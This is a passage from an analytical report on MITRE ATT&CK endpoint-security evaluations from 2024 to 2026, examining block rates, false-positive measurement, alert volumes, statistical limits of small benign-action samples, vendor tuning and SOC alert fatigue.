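Tests 3 to 6 bear on the dispute over isolated steps. In the detection run, their actions formed one continuous attack on a single machine. MITRE Engenuity split them into four tests for the protection run, and the block rate fell to between 55% and 73% in three of them. Test 4, which had the lowest rate, consisted of only two actions, copying the contents of the main disk and copying the registry, Windows' database of settings. Shen and colleagues conclude that isolated steps don't give products enough confidence to respond.

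Their conclusion is plausible, but the low block rates in Tests 3 to 5 could come from missing context, from stealth or from both. By their own account, these tests also used stealthier methods than the others, such as imitating a system administrator. Test 6 was just as isolated, yet 20 of 22 products blocked it.

Shen and colleagues also asked whether products could link single events into an attack. The Wizard Spider and Sandworm attack involved six machines, so its graph should have six connected pieces, or five for products that did not cover Linux. If a product has no record of an action that links two others, a piece splits. In one scenario, the Windows program rundll32.exe loads the malicious file that carries out the later actions. A product that misses this event can't connect those actions to the earlier download. The pieces stayed intact for 25 of the 30 vendors, and Shen and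 colleagues concluded that most products can connect the steps of an attack.

This overstates what the graphs can show. The researchers drew the lines themselves, and they counted an action as visible even if the product had only stored a record of it. An intact graph means that the product held enough data for someone to link the events, not that the product linked them or told an analyst. Products can record many actions without raising an alert. In the 2020 round, by Shen and colleagues' count, CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of 174 sub-steps but raised no alarm for 88 of them. Products recorded email collection in 95% of cases that round, but raised an alert in only 38% of those.

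The blocks suggest that linking was less consistent, since some products with an intact graph blocked late or never. Shen and colleagues also found that screenshots of SentinelOne's product showed detections on a graph of the attack, while those of Deep Instinct's did not. They found no evidence that products used what had happened on one machine to protect another.

### What a block leaves open

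The "Blocked" label records what happened to the attack, not whether the product told anyone. A product can delete a file automatically, as a dozen did with Mimikatz. An analyst who learns that a password-stealing tool was found on an accountant's laptop can ask how it got there and may find the intruder's way in. If nobody learns of it, the intruder may keep that access and try something else. A request for user consent does tell a person, but it goes to whoever is using the machine, who may be the intruder.

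Like a block, a "None" result doesn't show whether a defender noticed the attack. A product that lets an upload continue but sends the SOC an urgent alert gets the same result as one that misses the upload entirely. The detection results can't show this either, because they come from a run in which nothing interfered with the attack. Since 2024 they have also come from a different attack plan.

A block rate needs a false-positive rate beside it for the same reason a detection rate does. Nobody counted wrongful blocks in the first two rounds of protection tests, and Shen and colleagues list the missing figures as a limitation of their analysis. Most of the products blocked the Word document attack before its purpose became evident. Without a false-positive rate, we can't tell from the published results whether the products distinguished the malicious document from ordinary ones or had settings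 that would block many ordinary documents too.

Palo Alto Networks considers false positives most damaging when they lead to a block, because a mistaken block can interrupt processes a business depends on. It reports that the 2024 protection tests included 30 harmless actions that products should have left alone. That makes the 2024 block rates easier to interpret than earlier ones.

The tests also do not show what an intruder would do next, because the scripted case ends with the block. A real intruder could rename the tool, write a new one or move to another machine. Suppose a product blocks 90% of variants and the outcome of each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of five variants gets through is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and with ten variants it is about 65%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a product that detects the underlying behaviour may stop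 every variant, while one that detects only a particular file may stop none of the others. The published result for a single attempt does not distinguish between these products. A test of an AI intruder that ended at the first block would leave the same uncertainty, which is one reason to run such tests both with and without blocking.

Each blocked attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder. If an analyst has an independent 50% chance of reading and correctly interpreting a report of each block, the chance that the first four blocks all go unnoticed is about 6%. That chance rises to 100% if the product deletes the files without telling anyone.

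## How were benign activity and alert counts added in 2024, and what did they reveal?

In the 2024 round, MITRE's operators carried out harmless actions alongside the attack, and MITRE counted how many of those harmless actions each product reported or blocked. It also published how many alerts each product raised. Some products that detected every attacker action also flagged most of the harmless ones. Alert totals ranged from a few per attack to more than a million overall.

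### What MITRE changed and why

In 2018, Duff left buyers to weigh environmental noise for themselves, but by January 2024 MITRE had decided to measure it. In MITRE's call for participants (2024), Booth promised a focus on efficiency, including true and false positive rates, which he said "more accurately reflect the real-world performance of a tool". MITRE Engenuity's invitation listed background noise, measures such as false-positive rates, the removal of the telemetry category and the new protection tests.

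With telemetry removed, vendors no longer got credit for stored records that nobody had reason to look at. A product that recorded an attacker action without judging it suspicious now scored "None" for that sub-step. When MITRE's operator opened a command shell as Kmitnick in the first round, six of the twelve products produced only telemetry. Under the 2024 rules, those six would probably have scored "None". SentinelOne, which took part in 2024, says every modern product is expected to collect such records, so having them is no longer much evidence of quality.

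The harmless actions made it riskier for vendors to set their products to maximum sensitivity. Forrester says settings that alert on everything had skewed earlier results. In 2024, a product with those settings would still detect the attack, but it would also report the harmless actions and have a high false-positive rate.

MITRE scored only a limited set of harmless actions, so a vendor could still have raised thousands of alerts about everything else and shown MITRE only the ones that fitted. The alert count exposes that excess. Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reproduces MITRE's reason for counting alerts, which is that too many can overwhelm analysts and cause them to miss incidents or respond slowly.

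According to SentinelOne, MITRE also stopped relying on the vendor to search for evidence, and its analysts operated the products' consoles themselves, as a SOC would. This made it harder for a vendor to mislead them. But the analysts still knew which attack to look for, and AhnLab's *Achieving 95% Detections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 6* describes collecting evidence as a joint effort between MITRE and the vendor.

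### How MITRE scored the harmless actions

Under the rules that Palo Alto Networks reproduces, the operators run benign activity that is not part of the attack plan during the attack. If a product alerts on this activity or blocks it as malicious or suspicious, MITRE records a false positive. The alert must at least meet the criteria for "general", the least detailed of the three alert categories. MITRE calculates the false-positive rate from a chosen subset of the benign activity, so a mistaken alert about anything outside that subset adds to the alert count but not to the false-positive rate.

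MITRE's examples of benign activity include authorized users sharing files and routine system maintenance. Forrester adds that the operators used AppleScript, Apple's language for automating tasks on a Mac, to generate benign noise. Intruders also use AppleScript to run commands, so ATT&CK has an entry for it. A rule that flagged every AppleScript would catch those intruders but would also produce a false positive whenever an operator ran a harmless script. To score well on both detection and false positives, a product has to look at what the script does or how it was started.

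SentinelOne says the harmless actions came between the attack steps. This mix is realistic, but it makes some false positives debatable. If an administrator runs a harmless command on a computer that an intruder has just taken over, an analyst may well want to see it. Under MITRE's rule, an alert that calls the command suspicious is still a false positive. SentinelOne supported the new measurement but said it looked forward to helping MITRE refine it.

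The number of harmless actions is not entirely certain. In December 2024, Palo Alto Networks counted 20 in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase, but its later guide gives 20 and 28. MITRE's call for participants and results announcement give no number, so both counts come from a vendor alone.

The guide also lists 80 malicious sub-steps in the detection phase and 21 in the protection phase, and SentinelOne also reports 80 for the detection phase. If the counts are right, four out of five scored actions in the detection phase were malicious. A product that flagged all 100 actions would have a precision of 80%, although its alerts would not distinguish malicious actions from benign ones. On the invented network, the same product's precision would be 0.002%. Precision in MITRE's test is therefore a poor indicator of precision in a SOC, and the false-positive rate is the figure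 to use.

Some blocks counted neither for nor against a product. In one protection test, Palo Alto Networks' product blocked a remote login from a suspicious host in China. MITRE's operators needed that login to carry out the actions they meant to score, so they marked the test "Not Applicable". The company says it blocked eight of the nine remaining attacks and that no vendor without a wrongful block did better. Nobody could have checked such a comparison in earlier rounds.

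### Perfect detection with a 90% false-positive rate

The 2024 results look good if judged by detection rates alone. AhnLab, a participant, calculated the rates for all 19 vendors from the published data. Five products detected every attacker sub-step in the scenarios they entered, and eleven detected more than 90%. The lowest rate was 30%.

Booth told CyberScoop that certain vendors "had 100% detections, but their false-positive rate was also 90%". Others had a false-positive rate higher than their detection rate. He did not name any of the vendors. If MITRE scored 20 harmless actions, a 90% rate means that a product flagged 18 of them.

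The likelihood ratio for Booth's example is:

100% ÷ 90% ≈ 1.1

An alert from such a product is hardly any evidence of an attack, because a malicious action is only about 1.1 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger an alert. If both rates held on the invented network, the product would raise 20 true alerts and 900,000 false ones a day, and an alert would increase the chance that a given event is malicious from 0.0020% to 0.0022%.

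The absence of an alert would be more informative. If a product really detected every malicious action, any event it did not flag would be harmless, but it would leave only one harmless event in ten unflagged.

A product whose false-positive rate exceeds its detection rate has a likelihood ratio below 1. For example, one that flags 50% of malicious actions and 60% of harmless ones has a ratio of 0.83. Taken literally, its alerts are slight evidence that an action is harmless, and the actions it ignores are more likely to be malicious than the ones it flags.

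These ratios apply only to the actions in the test. MITRE included harmless actions of kinds that intruders also use, and most office activity looks much less suspicious, so a product that flagged 90% of the harmless test actions would probably flag a far smaller share of ordinary activity. Still, Booth's example shows that some products had great difficulty telling an intruder from a legitimate user when both did similar things.

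Even products with much better results left considerable doubt about whether an alert meant an attack. *The Numbers Game* (Zugec, 2024), a post for the vendor Bitdefender, reports that the company's product detected 91% of the attack with six false positives, none of them on Linux or macOS. If there were 20 harmless actions in all, that is a false-positive rate of 30% and a likelihood ratio of about 3. Bitdefender advertised six as a low number, and it may have been low for that round, but an alert with a ratio of 3 would leave an analyst far from sure when attacks are rare.

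The 19 products may not be typical of the market either. Palo Alto Networks counts ten fewer vendors than in the previous round and suggests that the harder test may have contributed to the drop. If vendors with noisy products were less likely to take part, the published results make the industry look better than it is.

### From single digits to over a million alerts

MITRE defines alert volume as the raw number of alerts a product generates during the full evaluation period. It records separate counts for the initial run and the repeat run after configuration changes. It also breaks the counts down by scenario and by severity, which is the product's own label for how urgent an alert is.

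Alert counts varied widely between products. Forrester found that some vendors raised thousands of alerts over the three detection scenarios, and one raised more than a million. That is an average of more than 12,500 alerts for each of the 80 scored attacker sub-steps. A few vendors showed each attack in full with fewer than ten alerts.

A SOC can ignore many low-severity alerts, so the total may overstate the burden. But even among alerts labelled high or critical, one vendor raised over 5,000 while others raised fewer than ten. Severity labels are also hard to compare across vendors, since a vendor that labels most of its alerts "medium" will have few high or critical ones.

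Alert count and false-positive rate measure different things. If ransomware encrypts 1,000 files and a product raises an alert for each, all 1,000 alerts are correct, but those after the first few are nearly useless. A product that raises only ten alerts could still raise half of them for harmless actions. Readers need the false-positive rate as well as the alert count and the detection rate. In its discussion of false-positive rates, SentinelOne points to its low number of alerts and its perfect detection rate but gives no false-positive rate.

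### Why one vendor cites 209 alerts and another 60,520

Bitdefender and ThreatDown each compared their product with those of other vendors, but they gave very different figures for a typical product. Zugec cites a median of 209 alerts for the products other than Bitdefender's. ThreatDown cites an average of over 60,520 alerts across all 19 vendors, compared with 504 for its own product.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of average. The median is the middle value when the products are ranked by alert count, so the size of the largest count does not affect it. The mean is the total divided by the number of products, so one huge count can raise it sharply. If five products raise 10, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000,000 alerts, the median is 200 and the mean is about 200,000. If the noisiest product had raised only 1,000 alerts, the median would still be 200, but the mean would be 362.

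The 2024 average of 60,520 alerts across 19 vendors implies a total of about 1.15 million. Forrester found that one vendor raised more than a million, which is most of the total. The other 18 averaged at most about 8,300, which is still far above 209 because several of them raised thousands.

The two companies also seem to have counted different things. Zugec also gives a mean of 35,000 alerts. For the 18 other products, that makes a total of 630,000, which is less than the noisiest vendor raised by itself. Leaving out Bitdefender's own product can't explain the difference. Zugec may have used only one of the two runs, or averaged each vendor's scenarios instead of adding them up. He can't have counted only high and critical alerts, because no vendor raised enough of those to produce a mean of 35,000. ThreatDown's total fits Forrester's finding, though ThreatDown doesn't specify which runs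 it included.

How noisy a product looks depends on which average it is compared with. ThreatDown's 504 alerts are less than 1% of the mean it cites, but more than twice the median that Zugec cites. If the counts are roughly comparable, ThreatDown's product produced more alerts than most. The median better describes a typical product, but the million-alert product should be mentioned separately.

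Bitdefender's comparison also mixes different units. Zugec contrasts the median of 209 with an average of three for Bitdefender's product, but the three are incidents, each of which can combine many alerts. Bitdefender calls them alerts in its press release. A fair comparison would count either incidents or individual alerts for every vendor.

### What grouping does to the count

Suppose an intruder takes 40 separate actions to log in with a stolen password, copy over a tool, dump more passwords and encrypt a server. One product raises an alert for each action. Another detects the same 40 actions but groups them, showing the analyst a single incident with 40 entries. Both products have a detection rate of 100% and hold the same evidence, but their alert counts are 40 and 1.

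The second product saves the analyst the work of connecting the alerts, which was rare in 2024, according to Forrester. Most products raised a separate alert for every step they judged potentially malicious, even when they had not linked it to an incident. This inflated their alert counts and left the analyst to make the connections.

SentinelOne claims to have raised 88% fewer alerts than the median vendor while detecting all 80 attacker sub-steps. If the median it used was close to Zugec's 209, that is about 25 alerts, or roughly one for every three sub-steps, so some alerts must have covered more than one sub-step.

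A product can also have a low alert count because it detects less. ESET reports that its Incident Creator, a module that groups detections into incidents, kept alert volume low in 2024 while its product detected every step of the attacks and most of the meaningful sub-steps. AhnLab calculated that ESET's product detected 61% of all sub-steps, the third-lowest rate in the round, so both grouping and missed sub-steps could have lowered its count.

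ESET argues that the missed sub-steps hardly mattered. Many were calls to operating system functions, and ESET says an analyst could reconstruct the attack without them. It argues that a product needs to detect only enough serious actions for the analyst to respond, and that reporting the rest can slow the response. This argument suits a vendor with a low detection rate, but it is reasonable up to a point. An analyst who sees stolen passwords being used to encrypt a server doesn't need a separate alert about the program checking the system language. However, missing a sub-step is harmless only if the product catches something else in time, and the number of missed sub-steps doesn't show whether it did.

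Products can lower their 2024 alert count by grouping more events together, but the count doesn't measure whether they grouped the right ones. A product might add an administrator's harmless file transfer to an incident, which may mislead whoever investigates. It might also merge two separate intrusions, so that the analyst closes both after dealing with one. The first mistake would leave the alert count unchanged, and the second could lower it.

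### The 2025 round

MITRE kept the emphasis on fewer and better alerts in 2025. When it announced the results, it said it had rebalanced the detection tests towards reliable alerts with enough context to act on, partly to reduce alert fatigue.

Forrester found a clear split among the 11 vendors. Products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of detections per scenario, while those from Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester says the low counts don't necessarily mean those products detected less, because they combined related alerts into single cases. It adds that many of the hundreds of detections were of medium or low severity, and that the console may hide some of them from the analyst.

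In the protection tests, any block during Test 6 was a mistake, since that test contained only harmless actions. Forrester names Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos as the vendors whose products blocked something. For the five vendors whose alert counts it describes, a low count and a clean result did not reliably go together:

| | Blocked harmless activity | No wrongful block reported |
|---|---|---|
| **A handful of detections per scenario** | Cybereason | CrowdStrike, ESET |
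| **Hundreds of alerts** | Sophos | Trend Micro |

The alerts and the blocks come from different tests, so the table can't show whether grouping makes wrongful blocks more or less likely. It does show that a buyer can't infer one result from the other. Cybereason's product presented the attack concisely but still blocked legitimate activity. Trend Micro's raised hundreds of alerts and, as far as Forrester reports, blocked nothing harmless.

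False positives are easier to identify in a separate test than they were in 2024, because no attack is in progress that could have caused an alert. A separate test is also less demanding in one respect, because the product does not have to tell harmless actions apart from similar ones that an intruder is carrying out on the same machines at the same time.

Test 2 was meant to cover an intruder who changes the trust settings between login services. These settings determine whose logins a company's systems accept. According to Forrester, MITRE dropped the test because legitimate administrative activity was too hard to distinguish from malicious activity. An administrator and an intruder can make the same change with the same account, and the only difference may be whether the company authorized it. A product that can't check authorization can avoid false positives on these changes only by allowing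 the intruder's changes too.

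## How much can a few dozen benign actions say about false alarms?

A few dozen harmless actions can expose a product that alerts on almost everything, but they can't show that a product raises few enough false alarms for a real network. A product that raises none on 20 harmless actions could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. MITRE's harmless-only test in 2025 used nine actions.

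### The nine actions in Protection Test 6

MITRE's *Scattered Spider Emulation Plans* lists Test 6 as a noise scenario for evaluating false positives, and MITRE's *Protections Test 6 Scenario (NOISE ONLY)* gives the full script. An operator connects to a Windows workstation by remote desktop, under the account of an employee called tharlaw. With pauses of a minute between most of the tasks, the operator then:

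1. schedules a daily backup script that runs with system privileges
2. writes a short note in Notepad
3. searches the web for Windows services to switch off to speed up the computer
4. lists the running programs with the command tasklist
5. displays the network settings with ipconfig
6. opens a remote desktop session on a server and signs out again
7. downloads TaskCoach, a to-do list program, from the public site SourceForge
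8. installs and opens TaskCoach
9. looks up the computer's language and region setting.

MITRE labels all nine actions "Calibrated - Benign" but assigns an ATT&CK technique to seven of them, all except the note and the web search. An intruder on a new machine might well do the same things, such as looking around, fetching a tool, trying another server and scheduling a task that survives a restart. The test is therefore harder than one using nine actions picked at random from an office day.

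Accounts differ on what counted as a failure. Forrester says a block was a false positive, and that a product should ideally raise no alerts either. CrowdStrike (2025) says the result label "Reported" means that the vendor reported a false positive, while "Not reported" means that it left the benign activity alone. AhnLab's *Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7* places those two labels among the detection categories, where "Reported" requires an alert that identifies the harmless action as malicious. It lists "Protected" and "Not Blocked" for protection.

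A product that raised an alert about the backup task but let it run would fail under CrowdStrike's description but pass under Forrester's. CrowdStrike was explaining a chart of the protection results, so its description is probably closer to what MITRE scored. If so, the Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos products that Forrester says blocked harmless activity may only have raised alerts about it.

It is also unclear which products took the test. The round had 11 participants, but ESET counts nine in the protection tests. Seven of those are Forrester's three and the four vendors that describe their own protection results (AhnLab, CrowdStrike, ESET and WatchGuard). The other two must be among Acronis, Cyberani, Trend Micro and WithSecure. A vendor's absence from Forrester's list therefore does not prove that its product passed, because the product may not have been tested.

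Cybereason advertises "100% accuracy with zero false positives", which contradicts Forrester's account. The claim could be true of the detection tests, which had their own harmless sub-steps, but Cybereason also applies it to protection. Elsewhere in the same post, it describes its false positives as "minimal" and "extremely low" rather than zero.

### Why MITRE discarded Test 2

Test 2 concerned the trust settings between login services. A company might change them after a merger to accept users whom the other firm's login service has checked. An intruder with administrator rights can change the same settings to make the company trust a login service that the intruder controls, and then log in as an employee. MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* lists one login service for the attacker and another for the victim.

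CrowdStrike confirms that MITRE discarded the test for all vendors. This was a reasonable decision, given how hard Forrester says it is to tell legitimate administration from an attack. Counting a block as a success would have rewarded products that also stop administrators from doing their jobs, while counting inaction as a success would have rewarded products that let the intruder in.

It is easy to mistake a discarded test for a failed one. VectorCertain, which sells a competing product, cited the discarded Test 2 as evidence when it announced in a press release that all nine vendors had a 0% blocking rate against identity attacks.

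MITRE did keep Test 7, in which an intruder with a stolen administrator account creates a powerful new role in Amazon's cloud. CrowdStrike says its product responded to the sequence of events, which included launching a server with the new role attached. That sequence is better evidence of an intrusion than the new role alone, since administrators create such roles too. But an administrator setting up a new service might do the same things in the same order.

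### One action, two labels

Most kinds of action that MITRE labelled benign in Test 6 also appear as attacks in the same round. The malicious examples below come from Sophos' account of the detection scenarios and, for remote access, from MITRE's *Protections Test 3 Scenario*.

| Kind of action | Harmless, in Test 6 | Malicious, elsewhere in the 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Reading network settings | An employee runs "ipconfig /all" | Malware runs "ipconfig /all" |
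| Remote access | A remote desktop session on a server | A session through RustDesk, a remote-control program |
| Downloading a tool | TaskCoach, from SourceForge | ADExplorer, which browses a network's accounts, from Microsoft's own site |
| Scheduling a task | A daily backup | A task that keeps a way back in for the intruder |

The malicious and benign commands in the first row are identical as typed, but the malicious one came from waitfor.exe, a Windows program into which the malware had injected its own code, as Sophos explains. An EDR product can record which program issued a command and use that information. CrowdStrike's *How to Test Endpoint Security Efficacy and What to Expect* similarly notes that an application may list the running programs, as tasklist does, before an update to find an old copy of itself that it must close, so a product that reported every instance would produce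 a great many false positives.

Whether an action is benign therefore depends partly on its circumstances, and a product may not have access to all of them. MITRE's staff know which actions are benign because they wrote the script, but at a company, someone may have to ask the employee.

The account used in Test 6 shows that a label can be debatable. In Test 1 of the same round, according to AhnLab, an attacker used the account tharlaw to download Snaffler, a tool that searches network drives. In Test 6, an honest employee uses the same account. MITRE may have reset the machines between tests, but if a product still held the records from Test 1, they would have justified an alert about the account. MITRE's label would make that alert a false positive, although most analysts would want to receive it.

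### What a clean result can prove

Suppose that each harmless action has the same independent chance f of causing a false positive. The probability that a product gets through n actions without one is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The bound is one-sided because it only limits how high the rate could be. For more than about 30 actions, 3 ÷ n approximates the bound well.

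| Harmless actions, none flagged | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The first row applies to Test 6, and the next two match one vendor's counts for the two phases of the 2024 round. CrowdStrike's claim of zero false positives also covers the 2025 detection tests. If those tests had 20 harmless sub-steps, the combined sample would be 29 and the bound would be about 10%.

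On the invented network, a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant 1,000 false alerts a day, and 0.001% meant ten. A test of 20 actions can hardly separate the two rates, because a product with the higher rate would pass it 98% of the time and one with the lower rate 99.98% of the time.

The true false-alarm rate is just as uncertain when a product makes a few mistakes. AhnLab reports about 90% accuracy on the harmless sub-steps of the 2025 detection tests. This means that its products flagged about one in ten, though AhnLab takes it to mean that they raised no alerts on normal activity. If they flagged two out of 20, the true rate could be as high as 28%.

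Small samples also make it hard to compare vendors. Suppose that all nine products in the protection tests had the same false-positive rate of 4.4% and made mistakes independently of one another. Each would have a two-in-three chance of getting through nine benign actions without a false positive, so on average six would pass and three would fail. Forrester's account implies the same split if all nine took Test 6. The results are therefore weak evidence that the three products Forrester names have higher false-positive rates than the rest.

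### When the actions are not independent

These bounds are optimistic because the actions in a short script tend to resemble one another. In Test 6, the operator used the Command Prompt for six of the nine benign actions, all on one computer and under one account. A product might flag all six because it treats Command Prompt use as suspicious, or flag nothing because it treats the account as safe.

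If 20 actions amount to five groups of four near-identical ones, a clean result provides little more evidence than one from five independent actions. The upper bound then rises from 14% to 45%. Repeating the script would add little, because a product with fixed rules will usually treat the same action the same way each time. Running the nine actions 300 times would not produce 2,700 independent trials.

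A block can also change the rest of the test. If a product deletes the TaskCoach installer when it arrives, the operator can't run it, so the next action goes untested.

On the other hand, each action produces many events. Installing a program creates files, starts processes and changes settings, and a product could raise a false alarm at any of those points. A clean result on nine actions therefore covers far more than nine events, which is a reason not to compare a rate per action directly with a rate per event. However, the events from one installation are too closely related to count as a large independent sample.

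Bounding the false-alarm rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent benign actions that raise no alarm. If an operator paused for a minute after each, as in Test 6, the pauses alone would take 50 hours per product. A program could carry out the actions, but someone would still have to think of 3,000 that differ in ways that matter.

### Is the lab's noise like a company's?

Even 3,000 benign actions with no false alarms would bound the false-alarm rate only for actions like those in the test. MITRE says it ran the protection tests on 12 virtual machines and the detection tests on 14. Forrester says the 2025 round used a more realistic network than before, including devices that did not run the vendors' software. It was still a new network that no working company used.

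Testing in a lab with public software could make a product seem to raise fewer false alarms than it would for a customer. Vendors can learn in advance that a public program such as TaskCoach is safe, but they may never have seen a payroll program that a customer wrote itself. A lab also lacks old, undocumented maintenance scripts and employees who log in at three in the morning to meet a deadline.

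The lab can also make a product look noisier, partly because MITRE chose mostly actions that intruders also use. Another reason is that some products judge an action partly by how unusual it is for a particular user or machine. Sophos, for example, gave the rarity of certain commands on a computer as one reason for investigating them. Almost every action is rare on a network built for a test, so a product that needs weeks of normal activity to learn from is at a disadvantage.

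Nobody can tell from the published results which effect is larger. MITRE warns that results "may not reflect performance in all production environments", in a notice that Field Effect (2026) reproduces in announcing that it will take part in the 2026 round. A customer can get a more relevant figure by running the product on its own network for a few weeks and counting the false alarms, although that would not show how well the product detects attacks.

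### Tuning for a known test

IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German trade-press article, calls the evaluation an open-book test because vendors can configure their products for an attacker they know in advance. Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, describes a "MITRE Mode", a version of a product tuned for the evaluation. He says many vendors in the 2023 round added a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool to the threats their products recognize. Chelmo works in marketing for Exabeam, whose products use data from EDR software, and he gives no evidence for the claim.

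If he is right, counting false positives would not have revealed the trick. A product that recognizes MITRE's own tool can detect the attack without becoming more sensitive to anything else, so its detection rate would rise while its false-positive rate stayed low. Neither figure would hold against an intruder with different tools.

Vendors could also tune for the harmless actions by suppressing, in the repeat detection run, any false positive they saw in the first, so the first run is the better guide to false positives. Vendors don't always advertise the same run. Cybereason gives its figures without configuration changes, while WatchGuard gives its detection figures with them.

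The script for Test 6 is now public, so MITRE would need new harmless actions for any later test. Chelmo proposes buying each product from a reseller and testing it as sold. This would remove the special configurations, though a vendor could still build exceptions for the test into the version it sells to everyone.

### What a small set of harmless actions can catch

A small test can still expose a product with a very high false-positive rate. A product that flags 90% of harmless actions has a one-in-a-billion chance of flagging none of nine independent ones. At a false-positive rate of 50%, the chance is one in 512. Even if the actions are far from independent, such a product is unlikely to pass.

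The evidence is also strong when a product fails badly. In 2024, Booth described products with a 90% false-positive rate. If each flagged 18 of 20 harmless actions, its true rate for actions of that kind is at least 72% at 95% confidence. That is high enough that the small sample gives no good reason to trust these products' detection rates.

Benign actions that resemble an attack also reveal more about a product than ordinary work with emails and spreadsheets. A product that raised an alert whenever an action matched an ATT&CK technique would flag seven of the nine actions in Test 6. A product that passes must be using some other information or ignoring those techniques altogether, and its detection results can help show which.

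### The 2026 round

MITRE has said little about how it will score the next round. In a notice for an information session, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* page promises "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". The notice does not define either phrase or mention false positives. Trifiletti writes that MITRE invited outside contributors to help shape the 2026 objectives and metrics, but does not describe the outcome.

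"No vendor-controlled results" might mean that vendors can no longer change their settings and repeat a test, or that they no longer help collect the evidence. AhnLab says that vendors and MITRE still collected the evidence jointly in 2025. Either change would make it harder for vendors to make their false-positive figures look better.

A "unified scoring framework" could mean one set of labels for detection and protection, which would clear up the confusion over Test 6. It could also mean a single score, a bigger break with MITRE's practice of publishing results without scores or rankings. A single score would need a weight for false positives, which is hard to set with small samples. With 20 harmless actions and 80 malicious ones, one mistaken alert raises the false-positive rate by five percentage points, while one missed malicious action lowers the detection rate by only 1.25 points.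 If the score were the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, one debatable label could lower a vendor's score as much as missing four malicious actions would.

The results do not appear to be out as of early October 2026. MITRE published the previous round's on 10 December 2025. It is also unclear how many vendors the results will cover. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike and Sophos, two of the 11 participants in 2025, have joined a rival programme. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told him in 2025 that MITRE tries to make each test harder than the last and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right".

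## What do alerts cost the people who must read them?

Alerts take up analysts' time. A team that gets more alerts than it can read will leave some unopened and close others after a glance, so a product can detect an intruder without anyone acting on the alert. This happened to the retailer Target in 2013 and to users of the phone software 3CX in 2023.

### From the queue to the response

In MITRE's 2024 protection test, a script uploads the user yoona's files to an outside server. If an EDR product at a company raised an alert about such an upload, the alert would go through five stages, and the SOC could lose it at any of them.

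The alert first joins a queue, usually in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects alerts and logs from across the company. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. About half of those surveyed said they process alerts by severity rating. If the product rates the upload "low", analysts may not read the alert until the files are gone.

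A junior analyst then takes a first look at the alert and either closes it or escalates it to a more senior colleague. If the company's own backups use the same copying program, the alert will look familiar, and the analyst may close it. Usually nobody looks at a closed alert again.

Someone then has to investigate who started the script, where the server is and whether yoona's employer approved the upload. The SOC may not have the information it needs. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that some clients with classified networks never let their SOC see the network diagrams. Another described a burst of unusual traffic from a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about.

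An analyst who decides that the upload is theft may still be unable to stop it. In the last stage, someone has to respond before the upload finishes, for example by cutting the machine off from the network. Many SOCs are outside contractors, and a lead analyst at one of them said his team can notify a customer but has no authority to shut down communications.

If a correct alert had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the five stages, 59% of correct alerts would lead to a timely response. A product with a 95% detection rate would then produce a timely response in 56% of cases.

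### Nine people and 13,764 alerts a day

Few SOCs publish their alert counts. One exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 active users and a nine-person SOC. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring tool raised between April 2018 and July 2022.

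The tool raised about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020. From December 2020, after the centre began automatically blocking some suspicious addresses, it raised about 25,000 a day. The automatic system dealt with 45% of those, which left 13,764 a day for the staff. If all nine staff worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing but read alerts, they would have 19 seconds for each.

Yang and colleagues worked with the centre's analysts to sort the alerts from the second period by cause:

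| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

The 0.01% figure covers only three attacks, over 19 months of the four years. One attack set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and the other two set off 12 and 1. The figure isn't the precision of the alerts, because the failed attempts were malicious too. But for an analyst looking for an intruder who had got in, the relevant alerts would have been about that rare.

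The attack with 1,101 alerts began at 03:42 on 10 November 2021, when an intruder logged in to a badly configured database server. Two minutes later, the intruder downloaded files to the server and began using it to scan other organisations' computers, which set off the first alert. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off. By then, the intruder had spent almost three and a half hours scanning outside networks and guessing passwords. The server had produced 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine on the network in a four-hour period.

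The delay may have been due more to the time of day than to the alerts. In 20 years of the centre's incident reports, attacks started more often outside working hours, but staff discovered most of them during the day, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. They discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays.

During the alert study, network alerts did not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks, and the centre learned of those from account owners or other sources. Yang and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to EDR products, whose alerts they did not have.

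### What analysts call a false positive

The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of his SOC's alerts were false positives. This was one person's estimate, and it depends on what he meant by "false positive". Other analysts used that term only for an alert with no real security event behind it. They used "benign trigger" for an alert that correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation, like those in the third row of the table above.

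One SOC had a customer that sold a fold-down table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that intruders use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert about an attack on the database. The SOC could not switch off the rule that triggered these alerts, because that rule also caught real attacks.

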